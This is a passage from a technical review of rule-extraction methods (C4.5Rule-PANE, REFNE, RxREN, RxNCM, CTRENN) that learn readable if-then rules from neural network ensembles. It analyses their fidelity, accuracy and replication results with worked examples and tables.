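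The rules differ from the ensemble mainly where the program simplifies them. Suppose that 40 patients in the relabelled data have both a and b, and that the ensemble labels 39 of them "yes" and one "no". The program could add antecedents to single out the exception, but a rule that covers one example has an estimated error of 75%, so the program will usually produce "if a and b, then yes". This rule corrects the ensemble if it was wrong about the fortieth patient, but adds a mistake if it was right. The program has no way to check which is the case, because the relabelled data no longer contain the recorded diagnoses.

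There is a limit to how much accuracy the rules can lose. They can be wrong only where the ensemble is wrong or where they disagree with it, so

error of the rules ≤ error of the ensemble + (1 − fidelity)

If the ensemble misclassifies 5% of patients and the rules have 97% fidelity to it, the rules misclassify at most 8%. If C4.5 Rule misclassifies 12% when it learns from the original diagnoses, relabelling is certain to reduce the error.

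Zhou and Jiang (2004), in *NeC4.5*, described a related algorithm that relabels the data in the same way but keeps the tree instead of turning it into rules. They argued that relabelling should help only if the original data contain wrong labels or fail to represent the full range of cases, and the ensemble is more accurate than a tree trained directly on those data. Clean records of all eight input combinations would already give C4.5 a perfect tree for the example network, so an ensemble could add nothing. An ensemble less accurate than the tree would mostly pass on its own errors. Zhou and Jiang found that NeC4.5's trees can be more accurate than C4.5's, which is consistent with these conditions.

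### The medical case studies

Zhou and Jiang first applied C4.5Rule-PANE to diabetes, hepatitis and breast cancer. They report that the rules generalised well to new patients, which they credit to the ensemble, and were easy to understand, which they credit to the rule learner. *A Rule Learning Algorithm Based on Neural Network Ensemble* (Jiang, Chen and Zhou, 2003) also reports strong generalisation for rules learned from an ensemble's output, on datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection widely used in machine learning.

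The if-then format is not enough to support the claim that the rules are easy to understand. An unrestricted tree can have hundreds of leaves, each of which becomes an initial rule, and Vilone and Longo later obtained very large rule sets from the algorithm.

Accurate rules can also rest on meaningless conditions. Suppose a hospital uses C4.5Rule-PANE to tell two types of leukaemia apart by patients' gene activity, with 38 patients for training and 34 for testing. It runs the program four times and gets four different rule sets, each of which classifies 33 of the 34 test patients correctly.

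A score of 33 out of 34 is 97%, but the sample is so small that the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 85%. It would be more troubling if two of the four rule sets used control measurements, which check that a test has worked and wouldn't be expected to reveal which type of leukaemia a patient has.

Such a measurement could get into a rule by chance. One informative gene might classify most of the 38 patients but leave six undecided, three of each type. A measurement unrelated to the disease has a 2 in 20 chance of ranking all three patients of one type above all three of the other. About 500 of 5,000 irrelevant measurements would therefore separate the six perfectly, and the program would have no basis for choosing a relevant gene over one of these. The rule set would still do well on new patients, because the informative gene would decide most cases. A control measurement might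 also really differ between the two groups, for instance because staff handled the samples differently, but a doctor would learn nothing about leukaemia from that either.

The usual consistency test would miss this problem because it compares only classifications. Each of the four rule sets makes one error. If they all misclassify the same patient, they agree on all 34 patients and count as perfectly consistent. If two of them misclassify different patients, those two still agree on 32 of the 34, or 94%. Yet a doctor would get a different answer from each rule set about which measurements matter. Comparing the antecedents as well as the predictions would reveal this, with little extra work once the rules have been extracted several times.

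### The Cluj-Napoca replication

Onaci and colleagues tested the method on five UCI datasets, four medical and one about cars. They trained on 80% of each dataset, tested on the remaining 20% and averaged the results over 100 runs. Their ensembles had 11 networks, each with one hidden layer of about ten units. They passed the relabelled data to several learners, including C4.5, which grew a tree as in NeC4.5, and PART, which builds rules from partial trees and so comes closer to C4.5Rule-PANE. The table gives error rates for bagging with simple majority voting and no random inputs.

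| Dataset | C4.5 | C4.5, relabelled data | PART | PART, relabelled data | Ensemble alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 39.38% | 36.70% | 38.45% | 36.16% | 35.25% |
| Heart disease | 47.35% | 45.56% | 48.83% | 45.11% | 42.02% |
| Diabetes | 26.58% | 24.88% | 27.07% | 25.10% | 23.73% |
| Breast cancer | 5.81% | 5.11% | 4.32% | 4.00% | 3.31% |
| Cars | 8.85% | 7.20% | 4.87% | 3.31% | 0.66% |

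Relabelling lowered the error in all ten comparisons, which is good evidence that it works, but the gains are small. On diabetes, C4.5 classified about 17 more patients per thousand correctly. On breast cancer, its error fell by 0.7 percentage points, but its error without relabelling was 5.81% in this batch of runs and 5.20% in another, so a difference of that size is weak evidence of improvement.

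The ensemble was more accurate than the trees and rules on every dataset. The trees and rules may have corrected some of the ensemble's mistakes, as Zhou and Jiang hoped, but they made more new ones. Onaci and colleagues did not measure fidelity, but the error rates limit how high it could have been. On the car data, the ensemble misclassified 0.66% of cases and the tree 7.20%, so the two disagreed on at least 6.5% of cases and the tree's fidelity was at most 93.5%.

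They also tried building the ensemble by boosting, which trains the networks one after another, each time giving more weight to the examples the last network got wrong. This worked about as well as bagging on the medical datasets. On the car data, however, relabelling with the boosted ensemble raised C4.5's error from 8.82% to 20.29% and PART's from 5.04% to 16.13%.

Onaci and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the ensemble. Their boosting procedure stops when the error falls below 1%, and a single network's error is already within 1–2% on this dataset, so the ensemble often consisted of only one or two networks. That explains why boosting could add little, but not why the trees got so much worse. The boosted ensemble misclassified only 2.35% of the test cars, so nearly all its labels for the training cars should have been correct, and C4.5 would have been learning from almost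 the same data as before.

A third learner, AdaBoost.M1, which combines many simple classifiers, did even worse, with its error rising from 5.24% to 29.34%. About 70% of the cars in this dataset belong to a single class, so always predicting that class would give an error of about 30%. A fault in the data that the learners received seems a more likely cause than a lack of diversity, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

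Onaci and colleagues report that relabelling by a boosted ensemble reduced error by about 8% overall, relative to each learner's original error, but this average covers only the four medical datasets. With the car data included, the error rose by 47% on average.

### Random inputs that resemble no real case

Onaci and colleagues then added up to five random inputs for each training example. Four or five usually gave the best results, whereas Zhou and Jiang had favoured three. C4.5's error fell by up to 70% on the car data but changed by at most three percentage points on the four medical datasets.

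The car dataset is a special case because it contains every possible combination of feature values exactly once. Three of its six features have four possible values and three have three, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations and so 1,728 cars. Every random input is therefore a real car, possibly one set aside for testing. With five random inputs for each of the 1,382 training cars, each car has a 98% chance of appearing at least once. The tree therefore learns from nearly every test car, labelled by an ensemble that is almost always right. This is legitimate because the labels come from the ensemble and not from the test data, but the result is little evidence of how random inputs would work on patient data.

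Tables of patients cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations of measurements. The diabetes data, for example, has eight measurements. If a few extreme values stretch the range of each one so that nearly all patients fall in one half of it, an input drawn evenly from the full ranges lands in the populated half on all eight only once in 2⁸ = 256 tries on average. The other 255 describe people unlike almost anyone in the data. None of the networks trained on such people, so their votes on these inputs are unreliable, but the rule learner treats those votes as correct labels.

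A tree of unlimited size can handle the unrealistic inputs by growing extra branches for them and leaving the others unchanged. A short tree has only a few leaves, so each leaf used for impossible patients leaves one fewer for real ones.

Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, tested how much this matters. In their framework, PRELIM, an accurate but opaque model labels new inputs for a readable model to learn from. Any method can generate those inputs, and they compared more than a dozen. They used 30 datasets with numeric features, trained on only 100 or 400 examples, and repeated each experiment on 25 different splits of the data.

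Almost every generator improved the trees' accuracy when the trees could grow freely. Arzamasov and colleagues also tested trees limited to eight leaves and trees whose number of leaves was tuned to suit the data. In these tests, with 400 training examples, trees that learned from uniformly random inputs tended to be less accurate than trees that learned from the original data alone. Many earlier papers neither restricted the size of their models nor tuned the models used for comparison, so they could report gains that a well-tuned tree of readable size would not have shown.

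The results for single rules put numbers on the damage. Here the goal was to find one rule that picks out a large group of examples in which a given class is unusually common. Arzamasov and colleagues scored such rules by weighted relative accuracy:

score = n/N × (n⁺/n − N⁺/N)

There are N examples, N⁺ of them in the class, and the rule covers n examples, n⁺ of them in the class. If a rule covers 40% of the examples, and 55% of those belong to the class compared with 30% of all examples, it scores 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.30) = 10%. With 400 training examples and a rule-finding program called BI, the average score was 8.9% without generated inputs and 7.5% when BI also learned from evenly drawn inputs labelled by boosted trees, an ensemble of decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones.

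Four generators did improve accuracy and fidelity consistently, and all four create new inputs close to real ones. SMOTE, for instance, picks a real example and one of its nearest neighbours and creates a point between them. Another uses kernel density estimation, as TREPAN does for numbers such as age, but applies it to all the features together. Each new input is a slightly altered copy of a whole patient, which preserves the connections between features. TREPAN draws each feature separately, which loses these connections. In Arzamasov and colleagues' tests with 400 examples, TREPAN's method also tended to make trees of limited size less accurate.

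Even the better generators don't always improve the rules. In 750 trials with kernel density estimation over all features, 400 training examples and labels from a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees), the standard rule learner RIPPER produced more accurate rules in 490 and less accurate ones in 258.

PRELIM did not include C4.5Rule-PANE, and its set-up differs in important ways. Its opaque models were ensembles of trees, not of neural networks. For trees and rule lists, the original examples kept their true classes. Arzamasov and colleagues also generated far more inputs, bringing the data up to 100,000 examples for trees. With 400 real examples, that makes µ about 249, whereas Zhou and Jiang's best value was 3. Three unrealistic inputs per real patient will distort a tree less than 249 would. The results are still a good reason to set µ to zero first, and to add random inputs only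 if they lower the error on real patients held back from training.

Real unlabelled inputs would be a better source than any generator. When Arzamasov and colleagues had the opaque model label such inputs, the readable models tended to be more accurate than with inputs generated by kernel density estimation, even though the real inputs never outnumbered the generated ones. A hospital with test results for thousands of patients without a confirmed diagnosis could use those records in place of the random inputs and leave the rest of C4.5Rule-PANE unchanged.

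## REFNE: short rules found by testing combinations of values

REFNE (Rule Extraction From Neural Network Ensemble) learns from the same mix of relabelled examples and random inputs as C4.5Rule-PANE. Rules from C4.5Rule-PANE can have any number of antecedents, but Zhou, Jiang and Chen (2003) designed REFNE to look for short rules directly. It checks whether one value of one feature determines the class, then whether two values together do, then three.

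### From single values to triples

According to Vilone and Longo, REFNE first picks a random categorical feature (one with a fixed list of values, such as blood type). It checks whether any of the feature's values occurs only in instances (rows of the data, real or generated) of a single class. If every instance with blood type AB has the label "healthy", REFNE creates the rule "if blood type is AB, then healthy". If no single value yields a rule, it tries pairs of values from two features, then triples. After the categorical features, it divides continuous ones, such as age, into intervals and treats each interval as a value. The search ends when the rules cover every instance or REFNE can find no more rules.

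On the example network, no single value gives a rule, because each one has an exception among the four inputs that contain it. REFNE therefore tests pairs of values, and for a and b it finds the following.

| a | b | Output if c is yes | Output if c is no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | rule for "yes" |
| yes | no | yes | no | no rule |
| no | yes | yes | no | no rule |
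| no | no | no | no | rule for "no" |

The other two pairs of features follow the same pattern, which makes six rules: three that give "yes" when two features are both yes, and three that give "no" when two features are both no. C4.5 Rule produced the same six, then replaced the three for "no" with a default rule. REFNE has no default rule, so it needs all six, because each covers one input that no other rule covers. For example, only "if a and b, then yes" covers the input with a and b but not c. REFNE's list is longer, but it lets a patient who receives a "no" see which two findings led to it.

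REFNE rejects a candidate rule if it finds a single exception. C4.5 Rule would accept "if a and b, then yes" when 39 of 40 matching patients are labelled "yes", but REFNE would reject it and look for a third condition. Generating more inputs makes the test stricter. If the ensemble predicts "yes" for 99% of the inputs with some pair of values, the chance that all matching instances are "yes" is about 61% with 50 instances and less than 1% with 500.

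A rule that few instances match, however, can pass the first test by luck. Suppose the ensemble classifies only 70% of the inputs with a certain combination of three values as "yes". There is still a 17% chance that five matching instances will all be "yes". REFNE therefore has a second check, which keeps a rule only if its fidelity exceeds a user-set threshold. A rule that passed the first test has 100% fidelity on the instances used to create it, so the second check can reject a rule only if it measures fidelity on other inputs.

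### Ties in the vote

An ensemble of ten networks can tie five to five when voting on a class. An odd number of networks prevents ties when there are two classes, but with three classes, eleven networks can still split five, five and one.

Tied votes among the networks are especially harmful in REFNE because it tolerates no exceptions to a rule. Suppose two patients have identical values for every feature, the vote on them is tied, and a coin toss labels one "yes" and the other "no". No combination of values that matches them can then become a rule, however many other patients it describes correctly. Zhou and colleagues built a tie-breaking procedure into REFNE. Any procedure that always gives the same answer for the same input avoids the problem, and adding up the networks' numerical outputs is a common choice. Vilone and Longo applied REFNE to single networks, so tied votes could not occur.

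### Cutting continuous features into intervals

For continuous features the original REFNE uses ChiMerge, which Randy Kerber published in 1992. ChiMerge starts by giving every distinct value its own interval. It then compares each pair of neighbouring intervals to see whether they contain the classes in similar proportions, using the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = sum of (A − E)² / E

The sum has one term for each class in each of the two intervals. A is the number of instances of that class in that interval. E is the number expected if both intervals had the same mix of classes, calculated as the number of instances in the interval times the class's share of all instances in the two intervals. The program keeps merging the pair with the lowest score until every remaining pair scores above a threshold. With two classes, a common threshold is 3.84, which intervals with the same underlying mix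 would exceed only about 5% of the time.

Suppose ChiMerge has reduced age to three intervals.

| Age | Disease | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 2 | 18 |
| 50–59 | 3 | 17 |
| 60–69 | 14 | 6 |

If the first two intervals had the same mix, each would contain 2.5 patients with the disease and 17.5 without. The actual counts differ from these by only 0.5, and the pair scores 0.23. The second and third intervals score 12.38, so ChiMerge merges the first two into 40–59. This new interval scores 20.37 against 60–69, so the merging stops and REFNE has two values of age.

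REFNE chooses the number of intervals for each feature based on that feature's data. STARE, an earlier extractor described in *A statistics based approach for extracting priority rules from trained neural networks* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2000), was also designed to do this and to avoid unnecessary discretisation.

However, ChiMerge processes one feature at a time, so it can remove a boundary that matters only in combination with another feature. Suppose an ensemble predicts disease when exactly one of age and blood pressure is high, and half the patients of every age have high blood pressure. About half the patients in each age interval then have the label "disease", so ChiMerge merges all the intervals. After that, REFNE cannot find a rule that involves age, even though the ensemble's predictions depend on it.

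Vilone and Longo replaced ChiMerge with a method that needs less computing. The version of REFNE in their comparison therefore uses different intervals from the 2003 algorithm, which gives it different candidate rules.

### The limit of three antecedents

According to Vilone and Longo, REFNE limits rules to three antecedents because its designers thought people couldn't understand longer ones. The limit also keeps the search manageable. With n features that have v values each, the number of possible rules with k antecedents is the number of ways to choose k features from n, multiplied by v^k. For 14 features with five intervals each, this number grows with k as follows.

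| Conditions | Choices of features | Combinations of intervals | Candidate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 5 | 70 |
| 2 | 91 | 25 | 2,275 |
| 3 | 364 | 125 | 45,500 |
| 4 | 1,001 | 625 | 625,625 |

The number of candidates depends as much on the number of intervals as on the number of conditions. With ten intervals per feature instead of five, there would be 364,000 candidates with three conditions.

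A search this wide also finds meaningless rules. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 instances, 80% of them "no", and 14 categorical features that each have five equally common values and no connection with the class. A combination of three values would then match eight instances on average. In about a fifth of the combinations, all the matching instances would be "no" by chance, which would give REFNE some 9,000 candidate rules. Each would be right about 80% of the time on new inputs because "no" is common. A fidelity threshold of 50%, which Vilone and Longo used, would accept nearly all of these rules, whereas a threshold of 90% would reject most of them if the program checked each rule on enough new inputs.

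Because REFNE limits rules to three conditions, it can cover an input only if three or fewer of its values determine the class regardless of the others. Consider a network that takes four yes/no values and outputs yes only when all four are yes. REFNE finds four rules with one condition each, such as "if the first value is no, then no", which together cover 15 of the 16 possible inputs. The remaining input is the only one for which the network outputs yes. Covering it would take a rule with four conditions, so none of REFNE's rules predict yes.

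REFNE can fail abruptly on a network that counts votes among its inputs. If the output is yes when at least three of five inputs are yes, any three inputs with the same value determine the output, and REFNE covers every case with 20 rules. If the output is yes when at least four of seven inputs are yes, REFNE finds no rules, because after any three conditions the other four inputs can still change the output. TREPAN could express this network as a single 4-of-7 test, and C4.5 Rule could express it as 35 rules of four antecedents and a default.

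Neural networks add up evidence from many features, so the class of an input near a class boundary often can't be determined from any three of its values. Vilone and Longo found that 11 of their 15 datasets contained inputs that no REFNE rule covered.

Short rules don't guarantee a readable rule set either. The 20 rules for the five-input network contain 60 antecedents in total, but the single condition "at least three of these five" expresses the same thing.

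### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Zhou and colleagues tested REFNE in different configurations. One produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy. Another produced less faithful rules whose accuracy was high, exceeding that of the original ensemble on new inputs. The 2003 paper left open which configuration a user should prefer, and Zhou took up that question a year later.

Zhou argues that when a network misclassifies an input, extracted rules must lose either accuracy, by giving the network's class, or fidelity, by giving the true class. Rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy, so if rules predict better than the network, making them fully faithful would lower their accuracy. Zhou cites six studies, including the REFNE study, in which extracted rules predicted better than the network.

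*NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method whose full rule lists have perfect fidelity, meaning that they always agree with the network. Their accuracy on test data is therefore the same as the network's. This follows from the definitions, so it illustrates Zhou's point without adding evidence for it.

Zhou's solution is to decide first what the rules are for. The goal of rule extraction *using* neural networks is an accurate and readable model, and the network is only a tool for getting one. The goal of rule extraction *for* neural networks is to understand how a particular network works. Zhou recommends dropping fidelity from the four criteria of Andrews and colleagues in the first case, and dropping accuracy in the second. A user who wants a readable replacement for an ensemble should then choose REFNE's accurate configuration, and one who wants to study the ensemble should choose the faithful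 one.

Zhou treats the replacement as the main goal of the field, since people choose neural networks for their accuracy. For someone studying a network, Zhou considers it a drawback for the rules to be more accurate than the network, because such rules cannot show how the network works.

### How much the two measures conflict

The argument shows that a conflict exists whenever the network errs, but not how large the conflict is. Suppose there are two classes, the network is right on 95% of inputs, and the extracted rules have a fidelity of 80% and an accuracy of 80%. These three figures determine how often the network and the rules are both right, both wrong, or only one of them is right, and which one.

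| Network | Rules | Share of inputs | If the rules switched to the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 77.5% | fidelity and accuracy would both fall |
| right | wrong | 17.5% | fidelity and accuracy would both rise |
| wrong | right | 2.5% | fidelity would rise, accuracy would fall |
| wrong | wrong | 2.5% | accuracy would rise, fidelity would fall |

The two measures conflict only on the network's errors, which here are 5% of inputs. On another 17.5%, better rules would raise both measures, so a researcher with rules like these should look for better ones before choosing between the measures. The choice becomes pressing when the rules already match an accurate network closely, or when the network is poor. If the network is right on only 60% of inputs, the measures conflict on the other 40%.

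Results from real data are consistent with this. Vilone and Longo found a strong correlation between fidelity and accuracy across their methods and datasets. They explain that 12 of their 15 networks classified more than 70% of inputs correctly, so the rules that copied a network best also tended to be right.

The conflict comes from the network's errors, though Zhou writes that confusing the two goals causes the dilemma. Picking a goal settles which measure to give up but doesn't remove the conflict. In a footnote, Zhou suspects that the dilemma depends on the amount of training data and the complexity of the task and the network, and leaves this to future work. This is plausible because all three affect how often a network makes mistakes.

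The advice to drop one criterion altogether also goes a little too far. Someone who wants to understand a network has no reason to maximise the rules' accuracy, but still needs the true classes to find out where to trust the rules. In the example above, the rules agree with the network on 82% of the inputs it gets right but only 50% of those it gets wrong. A doctor who wants to know when the network fails needs the second figure, which can't be seen from the overall fidelity of 80%.

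Fidelity is useful even to someone who cares only about accuracy, because measuring it doesn't require true classes. A hospital may have confirmed diagnoses for a few hundred patients and test results for many thousands. It can estimate the network's error from the first group and the fidelity of the rules from the second. If the two groups are alike, it can use these estimates to calculate an upper limit on the error of the rules, as with C4.5Rule-PANE.

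### Replies to Zhou

Later papers fall on both sides of Zhou's distinction. Johansson, Löfström and colleagues (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Opaque Models*, hold that accuracy is always the key criterion in predictive modelling. Arzamasov and colleagues likewise treat extraction as a way to learn better rules from small datasets. *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction* also focuses on accuracy, and examines whether a user can tell in advance if extraction will produce an accurate model. In tests on several public datasets, a few characteristics of the data were enough to predict this. By contrast, one goal in *Using rule extraction to improve the comprehensibility of predictive models* is to imitate the opaque model as closely as possible.

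Researchers have not generally adopted the two separate lists of criteria. The 2023 review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues still groups the original four together as measures of rule quality.

Some papers also treat accuracy as if it were fidelity. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) introduces a newer rule extractor and cites the high accuracy of its rules as a demonstration of high fidelity. In one reported design, the network was 96.3% accurate and the rules 94%. If the rules and the network never err on the same input, they disagree on 9.7% of inputs, and if the rules make all the network's errors plus some of their own, they can disagree on as little as 2.3%. Fidelity therefore lies between 90.3% and 97.7%, which is high either way, but the accuracy figures don't show how many of the network's errors the rules reproduce.

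Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, gives the most direct reply to this view and endorses it. Bewley sees no coherent halfway point between replacing the network with the rules and keeping the network in use, with the rules helping people understand it. The one exception is a network that solves its task perfectly, but Bewley notes that there would be less reason to explain such a network.

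Bewley argues that the problem is worse for agents, which are programs that act repeatedly in an environment, for example by driving a simulated car. Researchers usually have no list of correct actions to compare with, so they measure how well the agent does overall. Each action changes the situation the agent faces next. A tree that copies the agent almost perfectly can make one different choice, end up in a situation the original never met, and go wrong from there. In an experiment Bewley cites, the largest decision trees trained to imitate driving agents scored over 99.9% on test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

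Fidelity is ambiguous for agents. Researchers can measure it in the situations the original agent encounters, in those the tree encounters when it is in control, or in a selection relevant to a particular question, and the results will generally differ. Bewley considers the original agent's situations the obvious default for someone who wants to understand that agent.

Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, accept Zhou's two tasks and observe that earlier research on extracting rules from tree ensembles reports accuracy and neglects fidelity. They report both in their own experiments. They also distinguish external fidelity, which is the agreement between predictions that Zhou's formula measures, from internal fidelity, which is agreement between how the two models reach their predictions. One way to estimate internal fidelity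 is to rank the features by their importance to each model and calculate how well the two rankings match.

Given this distinction, Zhou's advice is incomplete for people who want to understand a network. On test data where b and c always match, the rule "if b then yes, otherwise no" has perfect external fidelity to the example network, but a ranking of features would show that the rule ignores a and c.

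## RxREN: value ranges found by removing inputs

RxREN (Rule Extraction by Reverse Engineering the Neural Network), which Augasta and Kathirvalavakumar published in 2012, examines one input at a time, whereas REFNE looks for combinations of values that determine the class. RxREN removes an input from the trained network and checks which examples the network now gets wrong. For example, if the network no longer correctly diagnoses diabetics with glucose readings between 128 and 190 when glucose is removed, that range becomes a condition in the rule for diabetes. RxREN treats yes/no values and numbers the same way.

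### Pruning the inputs

RxREN first sets aside the training examples that the network misclassifies, so its value ranges are based only on examples the network gets right. If a network misdiagnoses every patient under 30, none of those patients contributes to the ranges. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to understand the network.

The program then removes each input in turn and counts the new errors. Chakraborty, Biswas and Purkayastha (2018), in *Rule Extraction from Neural Network Using Input Data Ranges Recursively*, used this procedure in their own algorithm and described it as a loop. The program removes all the inputs whose removal causes the fewest new errors, then measures the accuracy of the smaller network. If the accuracy is acceptable, the smaller network replaces the old one and the loop starts again. Otherwise the program restores the inputs it just removed and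 stops.

Versions of the algorithm differ in how much accuracy the network may lose when inputs are removed. RxREN allows a fall of up to 1% from the original network's accuracy, which is five extra errors in 500 examples. The loop that Chakraborty and colleagues print allows no fall. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), a successor called RxNCM removes an input only if accuracy rises without it. Taken literally, this rule would keep an input that the network ignores, because removing it would not change the accuracy.

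Removing all tied inputs at once can also go wrong. For example, a network might have three yes/no inputs, where the first two are copies of the same laboratory result, the third has no influence, and the output is yes when either copy is yes. Removing any one input causes no errors, so the loop removes all three. Accuracy then drops sharply, and the program restores all three, including the useless one. It also has nothing to build rules from, since no single removal produced an error.

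### From errors to ranges

Let e_i be the number of examples that the network gets wrong without input i, and e_ik the number of those that belong to class k. The program gives input i a range for class k only if

e_ik > α × e_i

where α is a fraction that the user chooses, usually between 0.1 and 0.5. The range runs from the smallest to the largest value of the input among the e_ik examples.

Suppose that removing glucose causes the network to misclassify 40 patients. Of these, 34 are diabetic, with readings from 128 to 190, and six are healthy, with readings from 90 to 118. If α is 0.2, a class needs more than eight errors to get a range, so the diabetic class gets 128–190 and the healthy class gets none.

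RxREN writes one rule per class, combining the ranges of all the inputs that passed this test. The rule with the most conditions comes first, and the last class is the default. If body mass index (BMI) has the range 31–47 for diabetes, the result is "if glucose is between 128 and 190 and BMI is between 31 and 47, then diabetes; otherwise healthy".

The program then tries deleting each condition from the rules and leaves it out if accuracy does not fall. Next, it recalculates the limits of the remaining ranges based on how the rules now classify the examples, and keeps the new limits if accuracy again does not fall. Both steps measure accuracy against the true classes rather than fidelity to the network.

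The upper limit of 190 in this example comes from the network's errors without glucose, not from medical knowledge. Diabetics with a reading of 230 may have so many other signs of the disease that the network diagnoses them correctly even without glucose. They are then not among the errors, and the rule classes them as healthy unless the last step widens the range.

### The example network

Assume that the example network is right about all eight inputs and that removing an input has the same effect as setting it to "no". The removals produce these errors.

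| Removed input | New errors, as values of a, b, c | Class of both errors | Range for class "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes, yes, no and yes, no, yes | yes | a is yes |
| b | yes, yes, no and no, yes, yes | yes | b is yes |
| c | yes, no, yes and no, yes, yes | yes | c is yes |

All three inputs have two errors each, so the loop removes them together. The network then always outputs "no", its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, and the program restores all three. The class "no" gets no ranges because none of the misclassified examples belongs to it. The rule is therefore "if a and b and c, then yes; otherwise no".

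This rule agrees with the network on five of the eight inputs. It fails on the three inputs with exactly two yes values, which are the same examples its ranges came from. Each has one "no", so none can satisfy a rule that requires three yes values.

The clean-up helps a little. Without the condition on c, the rule "if a and b, then yes" agrees with the network on six of the eight inputs, as does "if a, then yes". No rule with a single "if" part and a default can do better. An "if" part over three yes/no inputs covers one, two, four or all eight combinations. The network outputs yes for four combinations, so a rule that agreed on seven would have to cover three or five. A rule that agreed on all eight would have to cover exactly those four, but no input has the same value in all of them. C4.5 Rule gets all eight right because it can produce three rules for the same class.

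The rule also depends on how the data encode "no". If they use 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no", removing an input sets it to "yes". All the errors then belong to the class "no", and the initial rule becomes "if not a and not b and not c, then no; otherwise yes". This rule also agrees with the network on five of the eight input combinations, but it fails on the three with exactly one "yes". Numeric inputs have the same problem. Zero can mean the average glucose reading, the lowest one, or an actual reading of zero, which no living patient has, depending on how the researcher scaled the data.

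### Why separate ranges miss interactions

A rule made of ranges describes a box, with one side for each input. Boxes work well when a class occupies one corner of the data. In a breast cancer dataset from Wisconsin, doctors scored features of each tumour's cells from 1 to 10, and a low score on any feature suggests a benign tumour. The algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues found a single range rule, which classifies a tumour as benign if its clump thickness is at most 6, its cell size and cell shape are each at most 4, and its score for normal nucleoli is at most 3, and as malignant otherwise. The rule classified 97.1% of test tumours correctly, compared with 98.4% for the network.

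Boxes fail when the effect of one input depends on another. One example is the network that predicts disease when exactly one of age and blood pressure is high, if removing an input means setting it to "low". Without age, the network misclassifies older patients with low blood pressure, who have the disease, and older patients with high blood pressure, who do not. Age therefore gets the range "high" for both classes, and so does blood pressure, which gives the two classes identical conditions. The rules classify one of the four input combinations correctly if the rule for disease comes first and three if the rule for "healthy" comes first, but the ranges don't show which order is better.

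The older patients who were no longer correctly diagnosed with disease all had low blood pressure, but the program recorded only their ages, so it missed the interaction between the two. Vilone and Longo blame this separate treatment of inputs for the heavy overlap they found among the rules that RxREN and RxNCM produced on larger datasets.

### Tests on small datasets

Augasta and Kathirvalavakumar tested RxREN on six public datasets: iris flowers, Wisconsin breast cancer, hepatitis, diabetes among Pima women, radar signals from the ionosphere, and German credit applicants. They reported that its rule sets were smaller and more accurate than those from other extraction methods.

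Chakraborty and colleagues later ran RxREN on three of these datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation. The last column gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common class.

| Dataset | RxREN accuracy | RxREN fidelity | Commoner class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 93.1% | 93.8% | 65.0% |
| Pima diabetes | 70.4% | 67.7% | 65.1% |
| German credit | 67.4% | 69.1% | 70.0% |

The breast cancer rules are good by either measure. On the diabetes data, the rules and the network gave different answers for almost a third of the patients, which is too many for the rules to count as an explanation of the network. On the credit data, the rules were less accurate than approving everybody would have been. In a separate test with 300 applicants, they classed 77 of the 93 bad risks as good and got 201 applicants right in total, six fewer than approving everyone would have.

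### RxNCM: adding the examples that the network gets right

RxNCM (Rule Extraction from Neural Network using Classified and Misclassified data), which appeared in 2017, takes its ranges from a larger group of examples than RxREN does. In the version that later algorithms inherited, this group contains the examples that the network misclassifies without the input, as in RxREN, and those it classifies correctly when the input is the only one left. *A rule generation algorithm from neural network using classified and misclassified data* (Biswas, Chakraborty and Purkayastha, 2018) also uses both kinds of example to find the ranges for each class.

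This can fix two of RxREN's faults. If a glucose reading of 230 is enough by itself for the network to predict diabetes, the range now extends to include patients with that reading. The duplicated laboratory result also stops being a problem, because either copy alone gives the right answer for every patient. Both copies therefore get the range "yes" for the class "yes", and the resulting rule is correct.

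The rules still cannot capture interactions between inputs. If a is the only input left in the example network, the output is always "no", which is right for four of the eight combinations. Adding the two errors from removing a gives six examples. The four "no" examples include both values of a, so they add no restriction. If α is below one third, the two "yes" examples give the same range as before, and the initial rule is again "if a and b and c, then yes". With a higher α, the class "yes" loses all its ranges and the rules predict "no" for everything.

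A 2024 successor called CTRENN provides a direct comparison, again with ten-fold cross-validation.

| Dataset | RxREN accuracy | RxNCM accuracy | CTRENN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 84.3% | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| Australian credit | 83.6% | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| Breast cancer | 91.7% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| German credit | 73.5% | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| Census income | 81.5% | 81.5% | 85.3% |
| Heart disease | 71.8% | 70.4% | 75.9% |

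RxNCM beat RxREN on four datasets, tied on one and lost on one. Its largest gain was on the bank data, but about 89% of the customers in that dataset turned down the bank's offer, so predicting a refusal every time would have matched or beaten both algorithms.

RxREN and RxNCM produced exactly two rules on every dataset, with two to five conditions, while CTRENN produced two to five rules with four to seven conditions. Part of CTRENN's advantage comes from using a C4.5 tree for categorical columns and ranges only for numeric ones. A range makes little sense for a column in which 1 means married, 2 single and 3 divorced, because a range that includes married and divorced people must also include single ones. CTRENN also tries putting removed inputs back, since an input that seemed useless may matter once others are gone. Where the ranges of two classes overlap, it assigns values to the class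 that is more probable there.

RxREN's reported scores vary widely between publications. On Australian credit, it scored 83.6% in these tests but 73.8% in those of Chakraborty and colleagues, who also used ten-fold cross-validation. This gap is larger than any improvement in the table. A new method's lead over RxREN can therefore depend as much on how the researchers trained the network and set up RxREN as on the new method.

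### Recursive successors

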